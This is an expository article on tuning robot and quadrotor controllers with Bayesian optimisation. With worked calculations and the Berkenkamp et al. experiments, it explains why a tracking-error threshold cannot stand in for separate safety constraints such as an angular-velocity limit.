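# Why a performance score cannot stand in for a safety constraint when a controller is tuned on real hardware, and what to add

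## Tuning a controller by experiment

Tuning a controller means adjusting the numbers in its control law, the formula that turns a machine's measurements into its next command. Engineers have long tuned robots, vehicles and industrial drives by hand, trying a value, watching the machine, and then trying another. An algorithm can do this instead. It runs an experiment on the real machine, computes a score from the result, and uses the score to search for values that improve the machine's behaviour. Whether ruling out values that score badly also keeps the machine safe depends on what the score measures.

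### A quadrotor told to move one metre

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four rotors. To move forward it has to tilt, so that part of its thrust points forward, and to stop it has to tilt back. A feedback controller works out how far to tilt, many times a second, from the latest measurements of where the vehicle is and how fast it is going. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, told a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 to move one metre, measured its motion with overhead cameras, and used this control law:

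tilt command = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × velocity

The multipliers k₁ and k₂ are gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts to a given measurement. Here the two gains are the controller settings that the search changes between experiments.

Both gains started at −0.4. The first multiplies position minus target and moves the quadrotor towards the target, while the second multiplies velocity and slows it down. When the quadrotor is at rest one metre short of the target, position minus target is −1, so the command is 0.4 and the quadrotor tilts forward. When it is 0.6 m short and moving at 0.5 m/s, the first term is 0.24 and the second is −0.20, so it flies almost level. At 0.4 m short and the same speed, the sum is −0.04, so it leans back and brakes before it arrives. If the second gain is too weak, the quadrotor arrives too fast, flies past the target (overshoot), and may swing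 back and forth several times before it settles.

An unstable controller makes the quadrotor's swings grow instead of dying out. A gain with the wrong sign causes this, because a positive k₁ tilts the quadrotor away from the target, which increases the error and so the tilt. A gain with the right sign can also cause it if it is too strong. Cameras, electronics and rotors all take time to respond, and a strong correction that arrives late pushes the quadrotor past the target, which triggers another strong correction the other way. The starting gains were already close to unstable. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that lowering them further, which makes the controller react more strongly, led to unstable controllers.

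The same behaviour has a second description that is easier to read. For a later set of flights, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, wrote the controller in terms of a time constant τ and a damping ratio ζ:

commanded acceleration = (1/τ²) × (target − position) + (2ζ/τ) × (target velocity − velocity)

The time constant, in seconds, sets how quickly the controller moves the vehicle toward its target. Halving it quadruples the push at a given distance from the target, so a small time constant means a high gain. The damping ratio sets how much braking accompanies that push. After a sudden change of target, an ideal system overshoots somewhat if the ratio is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more. A real quadrotor follows this ideal only roughly because it has delays and limited thrust.

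### From a flight to one number

In the quadrotor experiments, a five-second flight produces 350 samples of position, velocity, tilt and rotation. A search algorithm has to determine which of two flights was better, so the engineer picks a formula that reduces each flight's samples to a single number, the performance objective.

A common choice starts from tracking error, the distance between where the machine is and where it was told to be. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, squares this distance at each sample, averages the squares, and takes the square root:

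RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ ‖x_k − x_des,k‖² )

Here N is the number of samples, x_k is the position at sample k, and x_des,k is the desired position at that sample. Suppose a quadrotor is 1 m from its target for one second and then exactly on it for four. Its RMSE is √(1/5), or about 0.45 m, the same as if it had been 0.45 m off target for all five seconds. A lower RMSE is better, so a search that maximises its objective uses the negative of the RMSE.

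The one-metre experiment with the two gains used a different formula, a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. In its simplest form, it squares the distance to the target, the velocity, the tilt, the angular velocity (how fast the vehicle is rotating) and the tilt command, multiplies each square by a weight the engineer chooses, and adds everything up over the flight. RMSE depends only on position, whereas the weighted sum also increases with tilt and rotation.

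Berkenkamp and colleagues could not compute the best gains without flying the quadrotor, because they had no accurate model of it. The tilt command goes to a second, proprietary controller on board, whose workings they did not know, and they had no model of the delays in the loop either. When a controller designed from a model performs poorly, the reason is often that the model leaves out such things. Even in flight tests, the same gains score slightly differently each time, mostly because the quadrotor never starts from exactly the same spot.

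Experiments on the machine make up for the missing model, because every flight includes the real delays and the real inner controller. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that the engineer need not even know the control law, as long as they can change some of its numbers and observe the effect. However, each score requires a flight, which takes time and wears the machine.

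### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a way to tune a controller with few experiments. It fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses the model to choose each new trial, a step that requires only computation. Tens of experiments may be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to act as the controller, typically needs millions of interactions.

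The experiments can be plotted on a graph with one controller setting on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. Each finished experiment is a dot. A curve through or near the dots predicts the score for every untried setting. A band around the curve shows how uncertain the prediction is, and it is narrow at the dots and wide in the gaps between them.

The curve and the band usually come from a Gaussian process, which treats the scores at any finite set of settings as jointly Gaussian random variables. A function called the kernel, k(a, a′), determines how strongly the scores at settings a and a′ are correlated. Nearby settings have similar scores, and the scores at distant settings are unrelated. A number called the length scale determines how close two settings must be to count as near.

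With a single experiment the calculation fits on two lines. Suppose setting a₁ has produced the score y, the noise in a score has variance σ², and before any experiment every setting has predicted score 0 and variance κ². Then for any other setting a:

predicted score = k(a, a₁) × y / (κ² + σ²)

variance = κ² − k(a, a₁)² / (κ² + σ²)

With more experiments, a matrix inversion replaces the division, but the logic stays the same. The table shows the results for κ = 1, σ = 0.1 and a poor first score of −0.5, using the kernel from the quadrotor experiments, a Matérn kernel that allows fairly rough curves. The last two columns are the confidence bounds, set here at two standard deviations below and above the predicted score.

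| Distance from the tried setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.30 |
| One length scale | −0.24 | 0.88 | −1.99 | 1.51 |
| Ten length scales | 0.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

A well-known rule for choosing the next experiment is to take the setting with the highest upper bound, because the result will either be good or add information to the model. In the table, that setting is the one farthest from the setting already tried, because one poor result has made all the others look promising. After a good first result, the rule would choose a closer setting, though still well away from the first.

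This boldness is useful on a computer. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a cart balancing a pole, with one gain that can vary between −10 and −2. After three random trials, the model predicted good results near −10, where it was also very uncertain, so the search tried −10 next. On hardware, the far end of the range may hold an unstable controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues let each quadrotor gain vary between −0.6 and 0.1 and set the length scale to 0.05. The point farthest from the starting gains is the corner where both gains equal 0.1, ten lengthscales away in each direction. They note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun at that corner, where the gains are unstable.

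They had deliberately left positive gains in the range. An engineer would normally exclude settings that are sure to crash, but that only guards against dangers someone has thought of. Methods that improve a working controller in small steps carry less risk, since each new setting resembles one that has already flown. However, they can get stuck at a local optimum, and they need repeated flights to work out from noisy scores which changes improve performance.

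### Ranking settings and forbidding them

What a safe search needs is a second kind of information, and the standard way of writing the problem makes room for it:

maximise f(a) subject to g_i(a) ≥ 0, for i = 1, …, q

The letter a stands for the controller settings and f for the performance objective. Each safety constraint g_i is a separate function of the settings, and a setting is safe only if every g_i is at least zero. To keep a robot away from a wall, g can be the smallest distance to the wall during the experiment minus the clearance the engineer requires. To keep a quadrotor from rotating faster than 0.5 rad/s, g is 0.5 minus the highest angular velocity in the flight. The physical value that a constraint enforces, here 0.5 rad/s, is its limit. Nobody knows f or the g_i in advance. Each experiment gives one noisy measurement of each function, so a performance objective and two safety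 constraints give three numbers.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also poses the general control problem in this form, with an objective for the task and separate constraints on states and inputs.

A search can use a number to rank controller settings or to forbid them. Doubling every score, or adding ten to each, doesn't change which setting ranks best. But a number that forbids settings must have its zero in the right place, because settings on one side of zero are flown and those on the other side are not. A search can also rank settings correctly and still choose a useless one. In an example from Stenger and colleagues, a search that minimises only the energy a tracking controller uses will set all the gains to zero, and the machine will save energy by standing still. The search also needs a rule that forbids large tracking errors.

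Some searches require only the final settings to satisfy the constraints and may violate them along the way. That is acceptable if a violation means a spoiled batch or a wasted afternoon. If a violation means a broken machine, every trial has to satisfy the constraints, so the search has to start from an initial safe set (settings already known to be safe) and work outwards.

### One function for both jobs

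Stenger and colleagues date the first use of Bayesian optimisation on robot hardware to 2007, when Lizotte and others tuned a robot's gait. Their review covers 110 studies, published up to the end of 2025, in which every trial ran on a physical machine. The machines include walking robots, robot arms, prostheses, CNC machines and particle accelerators, and the vast majority of the studies tuned fewer than ten parameters. The search concentrated on leading control and robotics venues and was not meant to be complete, so the true count is higher.

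Of the 110 studies, 57 used the plain form of the method, which has no constraints to learn and no safety requirement during the search. Sixteen used some form of safe exploration. Most of this work has therefore relied on something other than the search algorithm to protect the machine. A plain search can still be safe if an engineer first narrows the range of settings until none of them could do damage.

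The safe branch goes back to *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. SafeOpt tries only settings whose score, according to the model, will very probably stay above a fixed minimum. This minimum is a performance threshold, so the same function both ranks the settings and determines which are forbidden. The paper tested SafeOpt on movie recommendation and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord as a therapy. A performance threshold suits movie recommendation reasonably well, because a low rating is itself the harm to be avoided. The abstract also lists robotic control as an application, but there the harm is physical damage to the robot, which is a different quantity from task performance.

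In the one-metre experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the performance threshold to a real quadrotor. They reasoned that an unstable controller will usually score much worse than a stable one if the experiment runs long enough. With the weighted sum as the score, no setting fell below the threshold in 30 flights. Their successor paper defined separate safety functions, g_1 to g_q, and reported a serious crash in a search whose only safeguard was a threshold on RMSE.

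## Why a good tracking score does not imply safe behaviour

Anyone who defines safety by a performance threshold assumes that every dangerous setting scores badly. On the quadrotor, this was true for the weighted sum but not for RMSE. Whether it holds depends on the machine, the score and the length of the experiment, and an engineer can often check it by hand calculation before the machine moves.

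### Where the threshold has to lie

The definition is still in common use. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call a performance threshold the usual definition of safety in safe Bayesian optimisation, though they add that separate safety functions are possible. A threshold J_min protects the machine only if no unsafe setting scores that well:

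J_min > highest score of any unsafe setting

Suppose a gentle setting scores 60, a brisk but safe one scores 70, and an unsafe one scores 65. A minimum score of 68 excludes the unsafe setting, but it also excludes the gentle one, which is safe. If the unsafe setting scores 80 instead, a threshold of 68 allows it, and a threshold of 75 allows nothing else. Whenever the best-scoring setting is unsafe, raising the threshold removes every safe setting before it removes that one.

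There is also a limit from the other side, because the search has to start somewhere. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that the threshold cannot even equal the score of the starting controller, since the algorithm could then never classify a neighbouring setting as safe. So a usable threshold has to fit into a gap:

highest unsafe score < J_min < score of the starting settings

This is a strong requirement because the starting settings usually perform poorly. Engineers choose them because they are known to be safe, and would have little reason to tune them if they performed well. Every unsafe controller must therefore score worse than this mediocre starting controller. It is not enough for unsafe controllers to tend to score worse than good ones.

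The requirement is slightly looser than this, because SafeOpt works outwards from settings it has already tried and may never reach an unsafe setting that lies beyond a wide band of low scores. But there is no such band when the change that makes a controller dangerous also improves its score. In that case, the search for higher scores leads to unsafe settings.

To test a performance threshold, we can think of a way the machine could be harmed, work out what that experiment would score, and compare the result with the starting controller's score. If even one harmful experiment scores better, the threshold cannot serve as a safety constraint. The examples below apply this test to tracking error. Their numbers are original calculations from simple models, not measurements.

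### Aggressive settings track better

Consider the quadrotor control law with time constant τ and damping ratio ζ, on an ideal machine that accelerates exactly as commanded. The machine is at rest, one metre from its target. Its tracking error e then follows

e″ + (2ζ/τ) e′ + e/τ² = 0, starting from e = 1 and e′ = 0

where e′ and e″ are the first and second derivatives of the error with respect to time. To get the total squared error, multiply the equation by e′ and integrate over all time, which gives ∫ e′² dt = 1/(4ζτ). Then multiply the original equation by e, integrate again, and insert that result:

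∫ e² dt = τ (1 + 4ζ²) / (4ζ)

The total squared error is proportional to the time constant τ, so halving τ halves the error, and more aggressive tuning always improves the score. The table shows this for ζ = 0.8. The tilt is the angle a quadrotor needs to produce the first commanded acceleration without losing height.

| Time constant τ | Total squared error | RMSE over 5 s | First commanded acceleration | Tilt | Delay that makes the loop unstable |
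|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 1.00 m²·s | 0.45 m | 1.2 m/s² | 7° | 0.64 s |
| 0.6 s | 0.67 m²·s | 0.37 m | 2.8 m/s² | 16° | 0.43 s |
| 0.3 s | 0.33 m²·s | 0.26 m | 11.1 m/s² | 49° | 0.21 s |
| 0.1 s | 0.11 m²·s | 0.15 m | 100 m/s² | 84° | 0.07 s |

The first row has the settings from which Berkenkamp and colleagues started their search on this control law, and the RMSE threshold would have allowed time constants as low as the 0.3 s in the third row. Between those two rows, the squared error falls by two thirds, but the vehicle's lean increases from slight to 49°, where it needs one and a half times its usual thrust to stay at the same height. At 0.1 s it would need ten times its usual thrust. The equation has no limit on thrust, so it allows an acceleration that no such aircraft could produce.

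Small time constants also amplify measurement noise. The control law multiplies position error by 1/τ², so reducing τ from 0.9 to 0.3 s makes the response to a false reading nine times stronger. A 1 cm error in measured position changes the commanded acceleration by about 0.01 m/s² at 0.9 s and 0.11 m/s² at 0.3 s. The multiplier on velocity only triples, but velocity is often the noisier signal. If software computes velocity by subtracting successive positions at 70 samples a second, a 1 mm error in one reading adds a false 0.07 m/s to the result.

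The last column of the table is perhaps the most worrying. For ζ = 0.8, the swings begin to grow when the delay reaches about 0.72 τ, so reducing τ to improve tracking also reduces the delay the loop can tolerate. A quadrotor with 0.25 s of total delay would be stable by a wide margin at τ = 0.9 s and unstable at τ = 0.3 s, although the second setting scores three times better under the ideal formula.

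Running the controller on a computer adds its own limit. Mishra, Wu and Xu (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation*, worked this out in simulation for a simple robot joint, one which in continuous-time theory stays stable however large the proportional gain K_p (the multiplier on the error). With a sampling interval Δt, the joint's own time constant T and its static gain K, their stability condition is

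Δt < 2T / (1 + K K_p)

For their standard values of 0.01 s, 1 s and 1, any K_p above 199 makes the loop unstable.

The damping ratio ζ has a similar problem. At a fixed τ, the squared error is smallest at ζ = 0.5, where it is 10% lower than at 0.8. But an ideal system overshoots a one-metre step by 16 cm at ζ = 0.5, compared with 1.5 cm at 0.8. A search that minimises only squared error will therefore choose ζ = 0.5, which gives a slightly faster arrival but more than a third less damping than 0.8.

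Someone might reply that real machines have delays, so that the score must get worse again at some point, and that the best setting will therefore be a sensible one. The first half of this is right. To see where the best setting ends up, take a cart that obeys speed commands but responds 0.2 s late. The controller commands a speed of k times the remaining distance, so that e′(t) = −k e(t − 0.2), and for a one-metre step the total squared error is

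∫ e² dt = (1 + sin 0.2k) / (2k cos 0.2k)

This is smallest when 0.2k = cos 0.2k, which gives k ≈ 3.7 per second. It goes to infinity at k ≈ 7.85, where the cart swings back and forth forever.

| Gain k, per second | RMSE over 5 s | Furthest travel past the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.301 m | None |
| 3.7 | 0.248 m | 0.24 m |
| 6.0 | 0.298 m | 0.70 m |
| 7.85 | About 0.8 m | 1.07 m, repeatedly |

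If there is a wall 20 cm beyond the target, the cart with the best score hits it. This is the case described at the start of this section, where the best-scoring setting is unsafe and no threshold on the score helps. In the third row, at k = 6, the gain is three quarters of the way to instability and the cart overshoots by 70 cm, but it scores slightly better than the cart at k = 1.5, which never overshoots. An engineer who started from k = 1.5 and ruled out every setting with a worse score would allow k = 6.

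Published tuning results also show searches moving towards higher gains. *Cascade Control* (2020) compares Bayesian optimisation on a linear actuator with relay tuning, a standard method that sets the gains from an oscillation it induces. Relay tuning gave a gain of 115 in the position loop and 0.05 in the speed loop, while the Bayesian search gave 225 and 0.37. Higher gains are not unsafe in themselves, and the paper's metrics include overshoot as well as speed of response. The paper also treats stability as a constraint on the gains rather than leaving it to the score.

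### A low average with a high peak

Most damage happens during brief events, such as a robot arm hitting a fixture once or a motor exceeding its current limit for a tenth of a second. RMSE averages over the whole experiment, so such an event can have little effect on it.

If a machine's tracking error is 0.05 m at 345 of 350 samples and 0.5 m at the other five, its mean squared error is (345 × 0.0025 + 5 × 0.25)/350 = 0.0060 m², and its RMSE is 0.078 m. A second machine with an error of 0.08 m at every sample has a slightly worse RMSE of 0.08 m. If the errors are toward a wall 0.3 m from the path, the first machine hits the wall and the second stays 0.22 m clear of it.

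The quadrotor can stray 0.5 m from its path in a realistic flight and still pass an RMSE cap of 0.2 m. Five samples last only a fourteenth of a second on the quadrotor, which is too short for a real vehicle to move that far and back, so suppose instead that the flight lasts five seconds. The quadrotor follows its path perfectly for three seconds and spends the other two on a smooth swerve that reaches 0.5 m before returning. The swerve takes about 14° of tilt, well within what the vehicle can do, and the RMSE of the whole flight is 0.19 m.

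No single error can exceed the RMSE multiplied by the square root of the number of samples, because a larger error would raise the RMSE even if every other error were zero. With 350 samples the factor is 18.7, so guaranteeing a clearance of 0.3 m from the RMSE alone would require an RMSE below 1.6 cm. No setting can achieve this in a one-metre step, because the vehicle starts 1 m from its target.

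Longer experiments make this worse. Adding 25 seconds of perfect hovering to the flight with the half-metre swerve lowers its RMSE from 0.19 m to 0.08 m, although the swerve is just as large.

Research on industrial machines often measures the peak error directly. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) tunes a CNC grinding machine under the constraint that the largest error after the machine reaches its working position must stay below a preset bound. Because this error is a maximum over the samples, good behaviour elsewhere in the cycle cannot compensate for it.

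### Instability slower than the experiment

A score can only include what happened before the experiment ended. Suppose a setting is slightly unstable, so that a 1 cm disturbance grows by about 22% every second. The disturbance reaches about 2.7 cm after five seconds and about 4 m after 30 seconds.

The growing error hardly affects the score of a five-second flight. If it is uncorrelated with the error from a step at τ = 0.3, it raises the RMSE from 0.258 m to 0.259 m. Berkenkamp and colleagues assumed that the scores in their RMSE flights had a noise level of 5% of the starting controller's RMSE. For the ideal starting controller in the table, that is about 0.022 m, some forty times the increase caused by the growing error. A single 30-second flight would make the problem obvious, whereas finding it by repeating the five-second flight would be slow.

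The unstable setting can even have the fastest initial response of all the settings tried. The search will then test similar settings to refine it, and will end by selecting it as the best controller found. The instability may become apparent only later, when the engineer runs the machine for an hour.

A tracking score can also mislead when an experiment ends early. Stenger and colleagues note that operators or automatic safety functions sometimes abort a run, leaving no usable score, and that one workaround is to use the data from before the crash. If the score adds up squared errors, a crashed flight can then score better than a completed one, because a shorter flight adds fewer terms. A flight that crashes after one second, and was never more than 1 m from its target, has a total squared error of at most 1.0 m²·s. The slow starting controller in the table accumulates 1.0 m²·s over its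 full flight.

### Quantities outside the score

RMSE depends only on position, so two flights with the same positions get the same RMSE, regardless of what the motors did. Fast vibration, even when violent, mostly does not show up in position because the motion reverses before the machine can move far.

A quadrotor that rocks from side to side by 5° three times a second moves only 2.4 mm either way, which is too little to notice in an RMSE of 0.26 m. But its angular velocity peaks at 1.6 rad/s, more than three times the limit of 0.5 rad/s. A slower rocking motion with the same peak angular velocity would move the vehicle much further, so the fastest oscillations are the hardest to detect from a tracking score.

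The effect is greater still on precise machines. A stage that vibrates with an amplitude of 0.01 mm at 500 Hz undergoes accelerations of about 99 m/s², ten times gravity, but the vibration alone has an RMSE of only 0.007 mm. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) describes a search on a high-precision motion system that minimises the average position error while keeping the velocity error below a limit at every frequency between 140 and 1,250 Hz. Velocity is a better signal than position for detecting fast vibration because, at a given amplitude, it grows in proportion to frequency.

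A good tracking score can also miss actuator saturation, which occurs when a controller commands more than a motor can deliver and the motor runs at its limit. A saturated machine can still be on course, and so score well, with no capacity left to respond to a gust or a bump. For their simulated joint, Mishra and colleagues added terms to the score for overshoot and for the fraction of time the actuator spent at its limit. They also ran a stability check and a short trial before fully evaluating each candidate, and these together rejected 11.6% of the gains they drew at random from within their bounds.

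A search can also go wrong by making the controller too passive. If the score is energy use, the controller that uses the least energy is the one Stenger and colleagues describe, with every gain at zero. On a cart on a flat floor, this controller is merely useless. A quadrotor whose position gains are all zero keeps whatever sideways speed it has, so a push of 0.2 m/s carries it 1 m off course in five seconds, and it keeps drifting until it hits something. This flight would easily pass a threshold on energy use. Measuring tracking error would have revealed the problem, just as measuring energy use would have revealed the problem with the quadrotor that leans at 49°. A search exploits whatever its score leaves out, so the way it becomes dangerous depends on what is missing from the score.

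### When a performance threshold is enough

Performance thresholds have a serious defence, and for one kind of danger, instability, it comes close to a proof. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that a long enough experiment exposes instability, and control theory has an exact version of this argument for the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In this standard problem, the machine is linear and the cost adds up weighted squares of its states and inputs over unlimited time. The weighted sum in the one-metre flights is similar but covers only five seconds.

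*Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) explains that the LQR cost goes to infinity as the gains approach the edge of the region where the loop is stable, so the cost works as a barrier. If a search allows only gains whose cost is below some finite cap, all of them are stable and some distance from the edge. This follows from the cost itself, so it doesn't depend on how the search chooses its steps. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) uses a lower bound on the cost that grows with the square of the size of the gains, so capping the cost also limits how strongly the controller can react.

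For the delayed cart, the barrier is the squared error, which grows without limit as k approaches 7.85. Even over five seconds, the RMSE is more than double its value at k = 6. A threshold would have caught the unstable cart but not the cart that hits the wall, because a wall 20 cm behind the target doesn't affect the cost until the cart touches it.

The barrier exists on a real machine only if the experiment is long enough. Every five-second flight gets a finite score, even with an unstable controller, so the score worsens gradually as the controller becomes unstable instead of jumping to infinity. The required length depends on the slowest instability that matters. If the disturbance again starts at 1 cm and tracking is otherwise perfect, it must grow at about 1.0 per second for a five-second flight to score worse than the ideal starting controller with τ = 0.9. For a 30-second flight the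 threshold is about 0.13 per second, so the longer flight would expose the instability with a growth rate of 0.2 per second and the shorter one would miss it. The score must also include the quantity that diverges, and something in the experiment must trigger the divergence. For example, a flight in still air may never excite an oscillation that a gust of wind would start.

Even a cost that rises to infinity at the edge of stability doesn't ensure that the loop stays stable when the real machine differs somewhat from the model. Engineers express this requirement as a limit on the H∞ norm, which measures how much the loop can amplify a disturbance at the worst frequency. The cost stays finite at this limit, so a search can lower the cost and cross the limit in the same step. Zhang and colleagues' own contribution addresses this problem. Two of the three search methods in their paper stay within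 the limit because of the particular steps they take, but a Bayesian search that jumps to wherever its model looks promising can still cross it.

The other part of the defence concerns violence. If the score includes the inputs and the rotation of the vehicle, then a harsh controller pays for its harshness. This is true, and the ideal step response shows how much it depends on the weights. The integral of squared acceleration over the step is 1/(4ζτ³), which is 27 times larger at τ = 0.3 than at 0.9. Add it to the squared error with a weight ρ, and for ζ = 0.8 the cost becomes

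cost ≈ 1.11 τ + 0.31 ρ/τ³

With ρ = 0.1, the starting settings cost 1.04 and the aggressive ones 1.49. The cheapest time constant is about 0.54 s, and a threshold near the starting score would exclude 0.3 s. With ρ = 0.01, the starting settings cost 1.01 and the aggressive ones 0.45, and the cheapest time constant of all is 0.30 s. The change happens at a weight of about 0.06. Nothing in the form of the cost tells an engineer which side of that number they are on. To choose the weight they need to know how much acceleration is too much, and someone who knows that could write it down as a limit. The weighted cost is also still a total over the flight, so a brief violent moment can hide in it as easily as a brief swerve hides in RMSE. (The same goes for penalties, which add further weighted terms to the score.)

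The 30 quadrotor flights under the weighted sum are good evidence that the approach can work. But they cover two gains on one vehicle, and it would be a mistake to assume the result holds for a score that drops most of the terms in that sum.

A threshold matters less if the dangerous settings have already been excluded. *Performance-Driven Cascade Controller Tuning with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses a weighted sum of overshoot and tracking errors as the score, but searches only a limited range of settings for which the system is stable. The score then only has to rank stable controllers, which a score does well. This approach needs a reliable way to find the stable range, from a model or earlier tests, and the range must still be valid for the machine's condition at the time of tuning. The range must also exclude every other danger that matters, since a stable controller can still let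 the machine overshoot and hit a wall.

Finally, in some tasks the score measures the harm itself. If a patient rates a therapy device's settings for comfort, and the harm to avoid is discomfort, then a minimum rating is a proper safety constraint, even though it uses the same function as the objective. Tracking error can also play this role. In a later experiment, in which the quadrotor flew circles, Berkenkamp and colleagues capped the RMSE at 0.2 m to ensure good tracking and set a separate limit for angular velocity. The cap was meant only to exclude flights that strayed too far on average, and it was a reasonable way to do that.

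A comfort rating can stand in for a safety constraint only if it covers all of the harm. A patient with reduced feeling may rate a current as comfortable while it burns the skin. An average over ten patients, or over ten minutes, can look fine when one patient or one minute was unbearable. The rating also needs an absolute scale. Stenger and colleagues observe that comfort is hard to write as a formula, so researchers often ask people which of two trials they preferred. These answers are enough to rank the settings, but a person may prefer one trial to the other and still find both intolerable. To get a threshold from such comparisons, the engineer has to include a reference trial that the person has already called just acceptable, and forbid any setting they like less.

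## What happened on a quadrotor with and without a separate limit

Berkenkamp and colleagues tried both definitions of safety on the same vehicle, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. Two of their searches used only a performance threshold, and two others added a limit on angular velocity.

| Task and controller settings | Score | What counted as safe | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-metre step, gains k₁ and k₂ | Weighted sum of squared states and inputs | A score not much worse than the start | 30 flights, none below the threshold |
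| One-metre step, τ and ζ | RMSE | An RMSE not much worse than the start | A serious crash ended the search |
| One-metre step, τ and ζ | RMSE | The same, plus angular velocity of at most 0.5 rad/s | No violation |
| Circle of 1 m radius, τ and ζ | RMSE | RMSE of at most 0.2 m and angular velocity of at most 0.5 rad/s | No violation at speeds up to 1.8 m/s |

### A threshold on the weighted sum

For the first search, Berkenkamp and colleagues divided the range of the two gains into 10,000 combinations and let SafeOpt choose among them. A laptop picked the gains for each flight in less than a second, so the flights followed one another without anyone stepping in.

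The first three flights used gains close to the starting ones, because the model had no data on any others. The search then took larger steps to find how far the safe region extended, and finally concentrated on the gains that scored best. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly, and the best gains moved the quadrotor to its target quickly and smoothly. None of the 30 flights scored below the threshold, and no failures were reported.

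The preprint describes the threshold as ruling out gains that perform significantly worse than the starting ones, but its formula doesn't match that description. The formula subtracts 95% of the starting score from the score of the new gains and requires the result to be at least zero. The scores are negative costs, so a starting controller with a cost of 100 gets −100 + 95 = −5 and fails. SafeOpt needs a starting setting that passes, so the description in words must be right, and the threshold lay slightly below the starting score.

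Thirty clean flights are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each flight had a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, a search of this length would still finish clean about one time in five. The starting gains may also have helped. Stronger gains were unstable, so the search began at the aggressive end of the usable range, and the better gains were probably mostly gentler. Following the score would then have moved the search away from the unstable gains.

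### A threshold on RMSE

The second search started from a much gentler controller, with a time constant τ of 0.9 s and a damping ratio ζ of 0.8. The task was again a one-metre step lasting five seconds, but the score was now RMSE. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the threshold as 75% of the starting controller's performance, so a setting could track noticeably worse than the start and still count as safe. (The signs are wrong here as well. Read literally, the printed formula rewards larger errors.)

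Under this threshold, the search classified time constants as low as 0.3 s as safe. The quadrotor then had a serious crash, which ended the experiment. The paper attributes the crash to measurement noise amplified by the high gains. Because the experiment stopped early, the region plotted as "safe" is smaller than the one the threshold would eventually have allowed.

The researchers set the length scale to 0.05 to encourage small steps, and later judged their choices conservative for this vehicle. The distance from 0.9 to 0.3 is twelve length scales, so the search can't have jumped there. It must have moved down through a series of flights, whose good scores allowed it to continue.

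The crashed flight's score is less clear. The quadrotor may have tracked well until late in the flight and passed the threshold, in which case the threshold itself allowed a dangerous setting. Or the crash may have ruined the RMSE, in which case the setting failed the threshold and the model had wrongly predicted that it would pass. The paper does not report the flight's score, its settings, or how many flights came before it.

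The threshold failed in both cases. For a search to be safe, the monitored quantity has to get worse as the settings approach the danger, so that the lower confidence bound reaches the limit before the machine does. Over much of this range, RMSE improves instead. In the ideal model, it is 42% lower at 0.3 s than at the start, so a stricter threshold would not have helped either.

### Why one threshold held and the other did not

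Berkenkamp and colleagues attribute the difference to the two scores. A quadrotor that shakes on the spot loses points under the weighted sum but almost none under RMSE.

The vehicle that rocks by 5° three times a second has a mean squared angular velocity of about 1.35 rad²/s², more than eight times the largest value possible for a flight that never exceeds 0.4 rad/s. The angular-velocity term of the weighted sum would therefore rise at least eightfold. Whether the total would then fall below the threshold depends on that term's weight, and neither paper gives the weights.

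This explanation agrees with the hand calculations for tracking error and is probably right, but the two searches alone can't establish it because they differed in more than the score. The control law was different, the second threshold was more lenient, and the second search began at the gentle end of the range, where better tracking meant more aggressive flight. Isolating the effect of the score would require tuning τ and ζ again with the weighted sum, or tuning the two gains with RMSE. The paper reports neither experiment.

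### The same step with a limit on angular velocity

For the third search, Berkenkamp and colleagues kept the same task, control law, score and threshold, and added the limit of 0.5 rad/s (about 29° per second) on angular velocity. They chose angular velocity because high values are a sign that the quadrotor is oscillating around its target.

The limit was tight because the step was difficult to fly at all with a peak below 0.4 rad/s, so even a gentle flight usually had a margin of less than 0.1 rad/s. The noise in each measurement was assumed to be 0.1 rad/s, as large as that margin. With confidence bounds at two standard deviations, as in the first search, it would take about five flights with the same settings, each peaking at 0.4 rad/s, to raise the model's lower bound for those settings above zero. A search can make better use of each flight by sharing data between settings, and here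 the length scale for angular velocity was 0.2, four times the one for RMSE.

This time the search stopped expanding before it violated the limit. It tried higher damping ratios instead of ever smaller time constants. The higher damping let it reduce the time constant slightly while the angular velocity stayed within the limit. The best settings it found were in the corner of the safe set with a small time constant and high damping.

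A search guided by RMSE alone would have had little reason to increase the damping. In the ideal model, raising the damping ratio from 0.8 to 1.0 increases the total squared error by 12%, and the time constant has to fall from 0.9 s to about 0.8 s to offset this. Extra damping is therefore worthwhile only if something else restricts the time constant. The paper's explanation is that the damping keeps the angular velocity moderate. The ideal model can't confirm this, because in that model a sudden change of target changes the tilt instantly, which makes the angular velocity infinite. On the real vehicle, the peak angular velocity depends on the delays and the proprietary onboard controller.

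The second and third searches are the cleanest comparison in the series because they differ only in the extra constraint, but the paper describes only one search of each kind. If the limit had made no difference and one of the two searches was bound to crash, there would have been an even chance that it was the one without the limit. One crash against none is therefore weak evidence that the limit helped.

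The settings each search tried are better evidence that the limit, rather than luck, prevented a crash. The search without the limit moved into a region of small time constants, where the quadrotor crashed, while the search with the limit stopped well short of that region because the measured angular velocity was approaching 0.5 rad/s.

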